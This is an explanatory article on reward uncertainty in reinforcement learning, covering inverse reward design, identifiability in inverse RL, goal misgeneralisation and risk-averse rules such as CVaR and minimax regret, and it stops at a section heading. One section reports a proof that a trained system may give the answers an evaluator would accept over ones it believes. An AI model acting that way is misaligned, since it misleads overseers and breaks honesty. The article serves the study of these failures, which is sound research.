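# How an Agent's Uncertainty About Its Reward Carries Over from Training to Unseen Environments

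## Agents that are unsure of their reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each situation or action. Most agents take this function as given. Some researchers have instead explored agents that hold a probability distribution over several possible reward functions and treat the one the designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent forms this belief in its training environments, which are the settings where it learns or for which the designer wrote the reward function. It then acts in test environments that it did not encounter in training, where the belief may or may not be useful.

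### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

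*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents examples on boards of at most ten by ten cells. The state consists of the positions of the agent and any objects on the board. Each action moves the agent one cell left, right, up or down, unless a wall is in the way. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 point for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

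Leike and colleagues also gave each board a second scoring function that the agent never observes. On one board, the visible reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, while the hidden function also subtracts 10 points if the agent pushes a box into a corner, where it cannot get the box out. The hidden function serves as the *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants in every environment, and the visible one is a *proxy reward*, which is what the designer actually wrote down.

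Many studies of reward uncertainty keep the reward function simple. They describe what happens by a list of measurable features, φ, give each feature a weight, w, and take the weighted sum:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Being unsure of the reward then means being unsure of a few numbers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who is designing an assistant that shops for flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Her true weights are therefore −1 per dollar, −5 per stop and −3 for a red-eye. She starts with only the weight on price, sees the assistant choose a $6 flight over the $7 nonstop she would have taken, and adds the −5 for stops. The assistant now picks the $7 flight, and Alice considers the job done, although the weight on red-eyes is still zero.

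Suppose the next search offers a nonstop red-eye at $6 and a nonstop daytime flight at $8. The proxy scores are −6 and −8, so the assistant books the red-eye. By Alice's true weights the scores are −9 and −8, so it should have booked the daytime flight. Alice had tuned the reward until the agent behaved well in the cases she tested, but many different weightings pass that test.

### A belief in place of a fixed reward

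In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made an early proposal for dealing with omissions of this kind, focusing on side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the robot should avoid damaging. One remedy they suggested was to leave the robot uncertain about its reward, with a prior (a starting distribution) under which random changes to the environment are more likely to be bad than good. They reasoned that the world already suits human preferences fairly well, so a robot with this prior would have an incentive to avoid large effects. They gave the idea a single paragraph and left open how to define the baseline for measuring change.

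Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tied the uncertainty to the training environment instead, and tried the result on a simulated robot that met lava only after training. The designer's reward, they argued, is an observation about what she wants, and one has to read it in the context for which she wrote it. If two reward functions would have produced the same behaviour in training, the fact that she wrote down one of them is no evidence against the other. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief:

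P(w | training evidence) ∝ P(training evidence | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that w are the true weights. The other factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if w are the true weights. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the *posterior*.

If the $7 flight in Alice's case runs by day, it was the right choice whether the true red-eye weight is 0, −3 or −30. The evidence is therefore equally probable under all three weights, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. But if avoiding a stop were worth only 50 cents to Alice, the $6 flight would have been the better one (red-eyes aside), so that weight becomes less probable. An assistant with this belief can at least detect that the $6 red-eye in the next search is a gamble. Researchers have proposed several competing rules for what it should do about the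 gamble.

### What the agent is unsure about

Researchers use "uncertainty" for different quantities, and a good estimate of one can be useless as an estimate of another. Most want to estimate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence and shrinks as evidence arrives. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains the term with a die. Nobody can tell which number will come up before the roll because the outcome itself is random. Doubt about the die's probabilities, for example because it might be loaded, is epistemic uncertainty.

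*Reward uncertainty* is epistemic doubt about how much reward a state or action earns. *EUBRL* (2025) has a compact formula for it, for an action a in a state s:

E_R(s, a) = Var over w ~ b of E[r | s, a, w]

Here b is the belief and w is a candidate model drawn from it. If all the candidates predict the same average reward, the variance is zero, however random the reward is. Replacing the reward with the next state gives a separate measure of uncertainty about transitions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Its tyres may grip the road differently, which creates uncertainty about transitions. Their method covers only reward uncertainty, and they left transition uncertainty to future work.

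*Value uncertainty* is uncertainty about the value of an action, written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from "myopic" uncertainty, which concerns only the immediate reward or the next state. The paper uses a chain of states to show the difference. Suppose the training data contain only action a at every state in the chain, and a new policy takes a in the first two states but the untried action b in the third. In the first two states, there is little myopic uncertainty because the data cover action a. But the value of taking a there is quite uncertain, because the policy will go on to take an action the data don't cover.

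An agent can be very unsure of the value of its actions even when the reward is certain. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained nine networks to estimate Q in small gridworlds with a goal worth +1 and a lava cell worth −1. The reward and the transition rule were the same in training and test, and only the starting layouts differed. When the networks disagreed about a move in a new layout, the disagreement therefore came from imperfect learning, not from doubt about whether the designer wanted the agent to avoid lava.

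*Environment uncertainty* is doubt about which MDP the agent is in. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In new zoos, peeking is the better strategy if the robot reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly. Ghosh and colleagues model the robot's uncertainty as a belief over whole MDPs, including both dynamics and rewards. Each test episode takes place in one MDP drawn from this belief, and the agent does not observe which one.

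Reward uncertainty is formally a special case of this, where the candidate MDPs differ only in their rewards. In the zoo example, though, there is no doubt that the robot should find the otters, so a good result on the zookeeper's problem is weak evidence about Alice's problem.

### How unfamiliar the test is

Test environments also vary in how much they differ from the training environments. The mildest case is a new instance from the training distribution. Procgen is a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. Under its standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. Even mild novelty can do harm, as in the zookeeper example, where the new zoos may come from the same distribution as the old ones.

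A harder case is familiar features in new combinations. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with simulated physics. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has met separately but never together. Rewards can be ambiguous when features always appear in the same combination. If two sensors always agreed in training, the true reward might depend on either, and the difference shows only in a test environment where they disagree. Such an environment can also reveal *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that behaved correctly in training competently pursues a wrong goal in a new environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing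 levels" for levels on which the proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour.

The hardest case is a feature that was absent from training altogether. If φₖ is zero in every training state, the product wₖφₖ is zero whatever the weight, and so the weight leaves no trace in anything the agent observes. Mindermann and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which cannot infer such a weight. More data from the same environment would not help. After training, the belief about the missing feature is simply whatever the prior implied. (A friction of 1.1, just beyond the range seen in training, is a gentler problem than lava, because there is at least a trend to extend.)

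### Measuring the belief and the behaviour

*Test regret* measures behaviour. It is the true reward that the agent loses in test environments compared with an agent that knows the true reward:

regret(π) = average over test environments M of [V*(M) − V^π(M)]

Under the true reward, V^π(M) is the expected total reward of policy π in M, and V*(M) is the best achievable total. In Alice's second search, the best flight scores −8 and the assistant's choice scores −9, so the regret is 1. Many reinforcement learning papers instead report the generalisation gap, which is training performance minus test performance. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes as a weakness of this measure that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

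Other measures describe the belief itself. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) defines a classifier as having good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is hard to check for a belief over rewards because each designer has only one true reward, so counting successes would require many designers, probably simulated. Entropy is easier to compute, but it measures only how spread out a belief is, so a low value means that the agent is confident, whether or not it is right.

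An exact posterior is usually impractical to compute for a neural network, so researchers commonly use an *ensemble* instead, which is several models trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. They take the average of the models' outputs as the prediction and the disagreement among them as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat each network roughly as a sample from a posterior with an implicit prior. This works to the extent that the networks disagree where data are missing, which the training does not guarantee.

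In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model, a network that learns to predict reward from a user's feedback, and having the agent defer to a human or act cautiously wherever the model was unsure. Ensembles were already a very strong baseline for estimating this uncertainty. But Leike and colleagues wrote that reliably handling states unlike the training data would need better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

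The remark still largely holds. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), estimation methods fail under severe shifts in the data, and confidence then stops tracking accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a standard correction, fitted on clean images, on classifiers of geospatial images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors.

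Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that even in simple curve fitting, an ensemble of ten networks came to agree in the gaps between clusters of training points, where nothing justified the agreement. Adding a suitable fixed random function to the networks preserved the disagreement and made it grow with distance from the data. This helps, but it relies on distance being a fair guide to similarity. Two flights that differ only in departure time are close by most measures, but Alice cares about the difference. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, curve fitting and value functions, so it bears on reward models only by analogy.

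### Correctness and generalisability

A belief can also go wrong with no neural network involved. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumptions behind a belief and the facts, for example when the true reward is not among the candidates. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, but had the agent assume that the reward was a plain weighted sum of features. The agent became confident in a wrong belief, with low entropy and high test regret. More evidence of the same kind might not have corrected this, because every candidate the agent could settle on was false.

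An agent's belief about its reward can be judged by its correctness and its generalisability. *Correctness* is how well the belief matches what the training evidence supports about the true reward. *Generalisability* is how well an agent acting on the belief performs in test environments, measured by the true reward. The literature has no standard terms for these properties. Some authors use "calibration" or "robustness", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to "the right kind of uncertainty".

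Justified uncertainty and good behavior can each occur without the other. A robot that avoids an unfamiliar object because it rightly has no idea what the object is worth will also avoid a giant pot of gold, a limitation of cautious planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that is certain, without evidence, that Alice would pay $30 to avoid a red-eye will still book exactly what she wants whenever daytime flights cost less than $3 extra.

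Ghosh and colleagues proved that if the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent updates on its evidence by Bayes' rule, then a policy's expected return in the test equals its expected return under the agent's belief. The policy that does best under the belief is therefore also the best choice for the test, on average over the environments that remain possible. The prior is hard to specify, because a designer like Alice doesn't know all the rewards people might have, let alone how common each one is.

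## What training can and cannot reveal about the reward elsewhere

A poor prior does less harm if the training evidence can correct it. Most research on how much the evidence can correct it uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Most of the theory assumes that the algorithm has seen enough behaviour to know the demonstrator's policy exactly. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the policy, and some of them would lead to opposite behaviour in another environment.

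### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when its action a* in every state s satisfies

Σ P(s′|s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every other action a

Here the sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from s′ onwards. The reward of the current state does not appear because the demonstrator collects it whichever action she takes, as Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rule of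 thumb produces a single answer, but the demonstrator's actual reward may not be the one it picks.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the ambiguity for a demonstrator who is slightly random. She takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so her frequencies show how much better one action is than another. For any such policy π, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, they proved that exactly one reward function produces π and has v as its value function:

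f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T is the transition rule, λ sets how random the demonstrator is, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which she multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Her behaviour fixes the first term, but v can be anything. On a ten-by-ten board with four actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. Her behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each cell must sum to one. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, however long she demonstrates.

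This ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent stays in the same environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared the ambiguity of many kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, including demonstrations and human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In a fixed environment, an unlimited supply of most of these kinds of data is enough to compute an optimal policy. Comparisons by a judge who never errs can fall short because they reveal only the order of the outcomes, and an agent that faces a gamble also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If the judge errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the error rates provide this information.

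All of these results assume that the algorithm has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error in this model is tolerable. An algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser can tolerate no error in that assumption. One that assumes a standard kind of noise in the demonstrator's choices can misjudge the amount of noise and still rank all policies correctly, but any other mistake in the model can make the ranking wrong.

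### A terrain that training never showed

Suppose an agent learns from demonstrations on boards that contain only grass and dirt, but other boards contain a third terrain. The feature φ is 1 on that terrain and 0 on grass and dirt. Its weight w is +1, 0 or −1, each with prior probability 1/3.

Because φ is zero throughout training, every path earns the same total under all three weights, and a demonstrator would behave in the same way under each. The training evidence D therefore has the same probability, c, whichever weight is true. By Bayes' rule,

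P(w = +1 | D) = (c × 1/3) / (c × 1/3 + c × 1/3 + c × 1/3) = 1/3

and the calculation for 0 and −1 is identical. Since c cancels, it makes no difference whether D holds ten demonstrations or ten million. The variance of the reward for a step onto the third terrain is 2/3 before training and 2/3 after it. If the prior had been 80%, 10% and 10%, the agent would have come out of training with 80%, 10% and 10%. The same happens if D is a proxy reward that the designer wrote, provided the agent interprets it by the behaviour it produces in training, as inverse reward design does.

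Training can still change the belief about an untested feature, but only if the prior links that feature's weight to one that training reveals. Suppose the weight of dirt is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and people tend to feel the same way about dirt and the third terrain. If dirt is −1, the probabilities of w = −1, 0 and +1 are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and if dirt is +1, they are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Before the demonstrations, each value of w therefore has probability 1/3. Once they show that dirt is worth −1, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The agent has learned about dirt and applied an assumption about people, and further training on grass and dirt cannot show whether that assumption is false.

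The agent might also take the absence of the third terrain as evidence, for instance that the designer did not think it important. That inference requires a model of how designers choose training environments, and this model could also be wrong.

Neural networks have no explicit prior, but they have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues remark that if the agent can reach very different states in training and in deployment, the learned reward will mostly depend on this bias. A network trained on grass and dirt will still output a number for the third terrain, and that number may look no different from one based on data.

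### Familiar states, new dynamics

A learned reward can also fail in an environment where every state is familiar, if actions have different effects there. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a board that wraps around at its edges. In training the floor is slippery, so the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. In the test, every action works exactly as intended. The following two reward functions, which depend on the direction in which the agent actually moves, fit their description:

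| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, the action "right" earns 1 on average under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Under both rewards, "left" earns −1 and "up" and "down" earn 0, so no demonstration there can distinguish A from B. On the dry floor, "right" earns 1 under A and −1 under B, so if the true reward is A, an agent that has learned B walks in the wrong direction forever.

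Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that training data do not constrain the average rewards, in a new environment, of actions whose effects differ there. For any true reward, any two transition rules, and any list of values for the actions whose effects differ between them, some reward function agrees with the true one throughout training and gives exactly the listed average rewards in the new environment.

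A small change in dynamics can do a lot of damage. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition rule differs from the training rule in even one state, the rewards that fit the training behaviour span a STARC distance of 1, the maximum. STARC measures the distance between reward functions by removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescaling what is left to a common size, and comparing the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below in the environment for which it is calculated.

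The same holds if only the discount factor changes, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. Skalse and Abate use an environment where the agent goes from a start state to an end state, either directly or through a middle state. Suppose a candidate reward adds 0.9 × 1000 for entering the middle state and subtracts 1000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 and the two terms cancel, so the behavior of a demonstrator with that discount factor doesn't reveal them. With a factor of 0.95, the loss counts as 950, so going through the middle state lowers the total discounted reward by 50. With −1000 in place of 1000, it raises the total by 50.

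These are worst cases, and reward B is contrived, since few designers would want an agent to move diagonally but never straight. An algorithm that prefers simple reward functions would probably choose A. Skalse and Abate note that such a preference can make the learned reward close to the true one with high probability, if true rewards tend to be simple and the assumed model of behaviour is good enough for simple rewards. But the choice of A would then come entirely from the prior rather than the demonstrations, as with the third terrain.

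The results about transition rules also require a reward that can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the current state and action, A and B are ruled out. Some ambiguity still remains, because the free part of Cao and colleagues' formula contains the transition rule T. Two rewards that are equivalent under one T will generally not be equivalent under another.

### Learning from several environments

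Because the formula depends on T, observing the same demonstrator in two environments with different dynamics can narrow down her reward, which has to satisfy the formula in both. On the ten-by-ten board this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns, the values of v in each environment. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments are "sufficiently different", the reward is determined up to an added constant, which does not change the policy. Observing the demonstrator under two discount factors has the same effect. However, their argument requires every action in every state to appear repeatedly in the data. If both boards contain only grass and dirt, the third terrain never appears, and its reward stays at its prior however much the boards differ.

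*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how many tasks an agent needs in order to learn a human's reward. The agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Her reward θ over states stays the same throughout, and each task adds a reward R that the agent knows. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers what she expects of any good driver, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

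They first proved that two candidates for θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. If θ and θ′ differ by more than that, setting R to −θ′ makes a human with reward θ′ indifferent between all states, while a human with reward θ still prefers some state to another. A task that offers a choice between those two states will then distinguish θ from θ′. A rich enough set of tasks can therefore reveal everything about the reward that matters for behaviour.

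An agent that can design the tasks itself learns quickly. In the construction by Amin and colleagues, the human starts in some state and either stays there forever or leaves for a reference state worth zero. For the third terrain, a task might add a bonus of 0.5 for being there. If w is −1, she leaves. If she stays, w must be 0 or +1, and the belief becomes 1/2 for each. A second task, with a penalty of 0.5, then determines w, because she stays only if w is +1. If the weight could be any number between −1 and 1, each task would halve the range, and ten tasks would narrow it to about 0.002. One task can test all states at once, so the number of tasks needed to reach accuracy ε grows as log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. However, the agent must be able to place the human on the third terrain, so somebody has to know that it exists.

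In a more realistic setting, the agent cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for θ and acts as though the centre were the true value. If the human finds that the agent's policy loses more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates the optimal policy. The demonstration rules out all values on one side of a hyperplane through the centre. The agent then fits a new ellipsoid around the remaining values, and the volume shrinks by a guaranteed factor each time. With d unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), whatever tasks the adversary picks. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε).

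The theorem limits the total number of mistakes, but the limit can be large. The explicit bound in the proof is 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε). With ε = 0.1, it allows about 100 mistakes for a world of four states (d = 3) and roughly 118,500 for a ten-by-ten board where each cell has its own reward. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. An agent could complete a thousand tasks on grass and dirt without a mistake and then err the first time it encounters the third terrain, just as it might have on the first day. The theorem does rule out an endless series of such mistakes. This makes the guarantee suitable for a household robot whose owner can correct it, but of little use where a single mistake could do serious harm.

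Amin and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the added rewards. The accuracy it can reach depends on a score they call "spread", which is high if the available policies differ in how much they collect of every feature and every combination of features. On a board of grass and dirt, no policy collects any of the third terrain. The spread is therefore zero, the theorem guarantees no accuracy, and no choice of added rewards can make up for the missing terrain.

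Combining different kinds of data can also help narrow down the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources that are ambiguous in different ways leave strictly less ambiguity together than either does alone. But they found that most sources within one environment leave similar ambiguities, and they considered data from several environments more promising.

### Small errors and large regret

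A learned reward is guaranteed to serve well in all tasks if it is accurate to within some tolerance in every state. Developers of reward models usually measure the average error over a dataset, which is a weaker test. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) warn that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to large regret.

A variant of the terrain example shows why. Suppose that one training sample in a thousand does come from the third terrain. Grass and dirt have a true reward of 0, which the reward model predicts perfectly. The third terrain has a true reward of −1, but the model predicts +1. The model is off by 2 in 0.1% of cases, so its average error is 0.002. The average is this low because the third terrain is rare in the training data. But an agent that maximises the predicted reward will head for the third terrain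 and stay there, where it gets 1 less reward at every step than an agent that stays on the grass.

Low error guarantees low regret if the data include every state-action pair and the error is small enough relative to the rarest pair's share of the data. Let ε be the average error, and suppose every pair makes up at least a share p of the data. No single error can exceed ε/p, because a larger one would push the average above ε by itself. The model's estimate of any policy's average reward per step is therefore off by at most ε/p. The agent might overrate its chosen policy by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so its regret is at most 2ε/p per step.

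In the example this comes to 2 × 0.002/0.001 = 4, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between −1 and 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. If p is zero, as it was when training contained only grass and dirt, no training error is low enough. Even with full coverage, the calculation holds only for the states and actions that the data cover, so it can fail in a new test environment.

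Numerical closeness is also a poor guide because two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank every pair of policies in opposite ways. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to this line of research, makes this point. If the true reward is 0.001 for each step to the right and the learned reward is −0.001, the error is only 0.002, yet the agent always goes the wrong way. Conversely, multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values greatly but doesn't change any decision. The STARC distance avoids both problems because it rescales the rewards before comparing them. But it is specific to one transition rule and one discount factor, so two reward functions can have a small distance in training and the maximum distance in the test.

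### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The ambiguity that limits what an algorithm can infer about someone else's reward also affects agents that infer nothing and only learn to score well. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave formal definitions for this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe, but the definitions apply to any training objective.

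They describe an environment and a set of distributions, each giving a version of the environment with some probabilities changed. Training uses only some of these versions. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the training objective and another goal if both have the same optimal policies in every training version. The other goal *substantially diverges* from the training objective if, in some version, every optimal policy for that goal performs very badly on the training objective.

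An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its policies are optimal for the training objective during training, but in new versions of the environment they are optimal for some other goal and do very badly on the training objective. An agent that only performs badly in an unfamiliar environment does not qualify, because it is not pursuing any goal well. In the terrain example, boards of grass and dirt are ambiguous between w = +1 and w = −1, but the two can diverge on a board covered mostly by the third terrain.

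From these definitions, Friedl and colleagues proved a lemma about training methods that might produce any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the objective and a substantially divergent goal, such a method might produce an agent that misgeneralises. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal everywhere is also optimal for the objective throughout training, so nothing in the method excludes it.

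Their main example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict either the truth or what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. They proved that perfect feedback in training cannot rule out a system that predicts the evaluator instead of the truth, if the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere outside training. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, every system that is optimal in training then gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of the ones it believes.

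The lemma implies that reliably preventing an agent from learning the wrong goal requires either training environments that separate the two goals or a training method that favours the right goal for some reason other than its score. It does not give the probability that the agent will learn the wrong goal, and it sets no numerical threshold for "very badly". Real training methods favour some agents over others that score equally well, so the actual risk depends on the methods' inductive bias, which the lemma does not address.

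A belief over rewards represents the ambiguity but does not remove it. The agent that gives each of the three possible weights a probability of 1/3 takes all three into the test and can account for the disagreement between them. An agent that has learned a single goal may have settled on +1 or −1 without evidence for either, and its performance on grass and dirt would look the same either way.

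## How an uncertain agent should act in an unfamiliar environment

Suppose the agent that considers +1, 0 and −1 equally likely values for the third terrain's weight w must choose between two routes to its goal on a new board. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. Route A takes four steps and crosses one cell of the third terrain, while route B takes eight steps and stays on grass. Route A is therefore worth 0.6, −0.4 or −1.4, depending on w, and route B is worth −0.8 in every case.

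### Planning with the average reward

The simplest rule is to take the route with the highest expected reward. Route A averages −0.4 and route B −0.8, so the agent takes route A. How unsure the agent is plays no part in this choice. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return of a policy as a product u·r. Here r lists the reward for every action in every state, and u lists how often the policy takes each of them, with later steps discounted. Only r is uncertain, so the average over the belief is

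E[u·r] = u·E[r]

which is simply the return under the mean reward. An agent that maximises expected reward thus behaves exactly as if it were certain that the mean reward was the true one. The mean of w is 0, so this agent walks over the third terrain as if it were grass. It would do the same if w were equally likely to be +1000 or −1000.

The equation assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the state and learns nothing more about the reward while acting. The spread of the agent's belief about the reward starts to matter if the agent can learn more in time to change its actions, or if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

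### Rules for a risk-averse agent

There are several ways to be risk-averse, and they disagree even about two routes:

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.4 | −0.8 | A |
| Worst case | −1.4 | −0.8 | B |
| Mean minus 1 × variance | −1.07 | −0.8 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.73 | −0.8 | A |
| Average over the worst half of the belief | −1.07 | −0.8 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.6 | 1.4 | A |

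The *worst-case* rule, or maximin, scores each policy by its return under the least favourable candidate reward. It ignores how probable the candidates are, so the agent would take the long way round even if w = −1 had a probability of one in a million. (The result can also depend on whether the agent assumes one worst reward for the whole route or a separate one for each step, which matters in the experiments on inverse reward design.)

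A *variance penalty* does use the probabilities. The agent subtracts a multiple of each route's variance from its mean. Route A has a variance of 2/3, and the agent takes it if the multiple is below 0.6 and takes route B if the multiple is above 0.6. The agent's belief doesn't determine which multiple is right. The penalty also lowers a route's score when the route might turn out better than expected. Suppose w could only be 0, 0 or +3, with probability 1/3 each. Route A would then beat route B under every candidate, but its variance would be 2. With a multiple of 1, route A would score 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and the agent would still take route B.

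*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) avoids this mistake because it looks only at the bad end of the belief. It is the average return over the worst part of the belief, for instance the worst half or the worst 5%. For route A, the worst half consists of the third of the belief where w = −1 and another sixth where w = 0, which gives (1/3 × −1.4 + 1/6 × −0.4) / (1/2) = −1.07. Brown and colleagues use a formula that works for any belief, where X is the return and 1 − α is the share of the belief to average over:

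CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

This becomes the worst-case rule when the share is very small and the mean when the share is the whole belief. In the example, the agent switches from route B to route A once the share exceeds about 71%.

An older measure, value at risk, is the return at the cutoff for the worst outcomes, so it ignores how much worse returns can get beyond that cutoff. Finding the policy that maximises it is also NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Brown and colleagues showed that a linear program can find the best policy for CVaR in polynomial time if the environment has finitely many states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and unknown dynamics by improving the policy in small steps.

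The methods in both papers maximise a blend, λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, and let the user choose λ. In the terrain example, if CVaR covers the worst third of the belief, the agent takes route A for any λ above 0.6. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that finds an unknown floor pattern. The two may be equally unsure, but the car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can probably carry on. How cautious an agent should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and somebody has to decide the level of caution separately from the belief.

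*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one for the same reward and chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, adapted this criterion from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had suggested it without endorsing it. Route A yields 0.6 less reward than route B if w = −1, and route B yields 1.4 less than route A if w = +1. The agent takes route A because its largest possible regret is smaller. It can do better by taking route A with probability 0.7 and route B otherwise, which keeps its expected regret to at most 0.42 whatever w is.

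Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to the worst-case rule, which they consider too conservative, because it counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate reward. But the rule weighs missing a large gain as heavily as suffering an equal loss. If w could be +1000 or −1000, the largest regrets are 999.6 for route A and 1000.4 for route B, so the agent chooses route A and still crosses the unknown cell. This choice is hard to defend if −1000 represents losing the robot.

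Minimax regret also requires a lot of computation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) starts from the result that the general problem is intractable. Each round of Regan and Boutilier's exact method requires solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Later researchers have trained neural networks to approximate minimax regret instead.

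### The value of finding out

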